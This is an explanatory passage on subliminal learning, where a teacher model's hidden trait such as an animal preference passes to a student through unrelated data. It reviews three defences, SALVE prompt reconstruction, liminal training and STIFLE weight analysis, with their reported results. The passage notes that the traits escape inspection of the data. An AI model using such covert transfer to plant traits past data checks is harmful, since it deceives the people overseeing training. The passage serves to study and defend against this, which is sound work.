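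### Detecting a hidden trait

Checking the data before training may not reveal a hidden trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compared a model's average activations on 512 samples from a teacher that preferred a particular animal with its average activations on 512 ordinary number sequences, and found no sign of the animal. Gradients revealed part of the preference in some cases, but nothing when the teacher's preference came from a prompt.

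Hu and colleagues had more success with exactly those cases by trying to reconstruct the teacher's prompt. Let *s*\* be the hidden prompt and *s* a guess. If the model with prompt *s* has to predict the teacher's responses, its average loss is

constant + average over *x* of KL(*p*(· | *x*, *s*\*) ‖ *p*(· | *x*, *s*))

The true prompt gives the lowest possible loss because its divergence is zero. Trying every possible prompt is infeasible, so the program, SALVE, starts with a prompt made of adjustable numbers instead of words, improves it by gradient descent, and has the model put the result into words. SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time and keeps the versions with the lowest loss.

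Across four animals with five runs each, 18 of the 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. None of the seven standard methods for optimising prompts succeeded, though an earlier method that also puts adjustable prompts into words did so 17 times. SALVE sometimes recovered the trait from data that had no effect on the student, so recovering a trait doesn't mean that training on the data would pass it to the student. The proof assumes that the trait comes from a prompt, but an unwanted trait in a rewriter would more often come from its training, and then there may be no short prompt to recover.

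### Limiting the transfer during training

Yanagisawa and colleagues change the training instead of the data. Their method, liminal training, adds a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions:

loss = ordinary loss + *λ* · KL(original model ‖ student)

The weight *λ* is 1 during the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero. The defender doesn't have to know what the trait is. The penalty works best early in training, and it was less effective when added only after the student had begun to acquire the trait.

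Ordinary fine-tuning on number sequences raised the average probability that a student would name the teacher's favourite animal first. The increase was 3.0 percentage points across five models, compared with 0.2 under liminal training. When the models were trained on worked solutions to mathematics problems instead, the increases were 3.32 and 0.85 points. Gemma 3 4B was the most susceptible, with increases of 13.32 and 4.14 points, so liminal training did not always stop the transfer. Students trained this way still learned most of the mathematics, with accuracy rising by 22.2 points on average, compared with 23.0 under ordinary fine-tuning, although Llama 3 8B improved by 7.3 points less.

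Egan and colleagues look for the trait in the weights after training. Their method, STIFLE, needs several datasets on different tasks from the same teacher. The defender fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each dataset and records the change in its weights. The teacher's trait should contribute about equally to every change, while skills such as programming should contribute much more to some than to others. STIFLE therefore averages the changes and divides the average's component in each direction by the variance of the changes in that direction.

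Suppose a trait contributes 1 on average with a variance of 0.01, and a skill contributes 5 with a variance of 4. The average change points mostly towards the skill. Dividing each average by its variance gives 1/0.01 = 100 for the trait and 5/4 = 1.25 for the skill, so the result points almost entirely towards the trait. Egan and colleagues prove that the method finds the trait if the trait is much more consistent than any skill and doesn't vary along with the skills. They report that removing the direction from the weights suppressed animal preferences with almost no effect on the tasks.

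A defender could apply this method to a rewriter by having it rewrite several different datasets. The rewriter's unwanted traits should then appear in the weight change from each dataset, but so should harmless habits such as terse wording. The method always returns a direction, even if it doesn't correspond to a trait, so the defender has to exaggerate that direction in the model and see how the model's behaviour changes before deciding whether to remove it.
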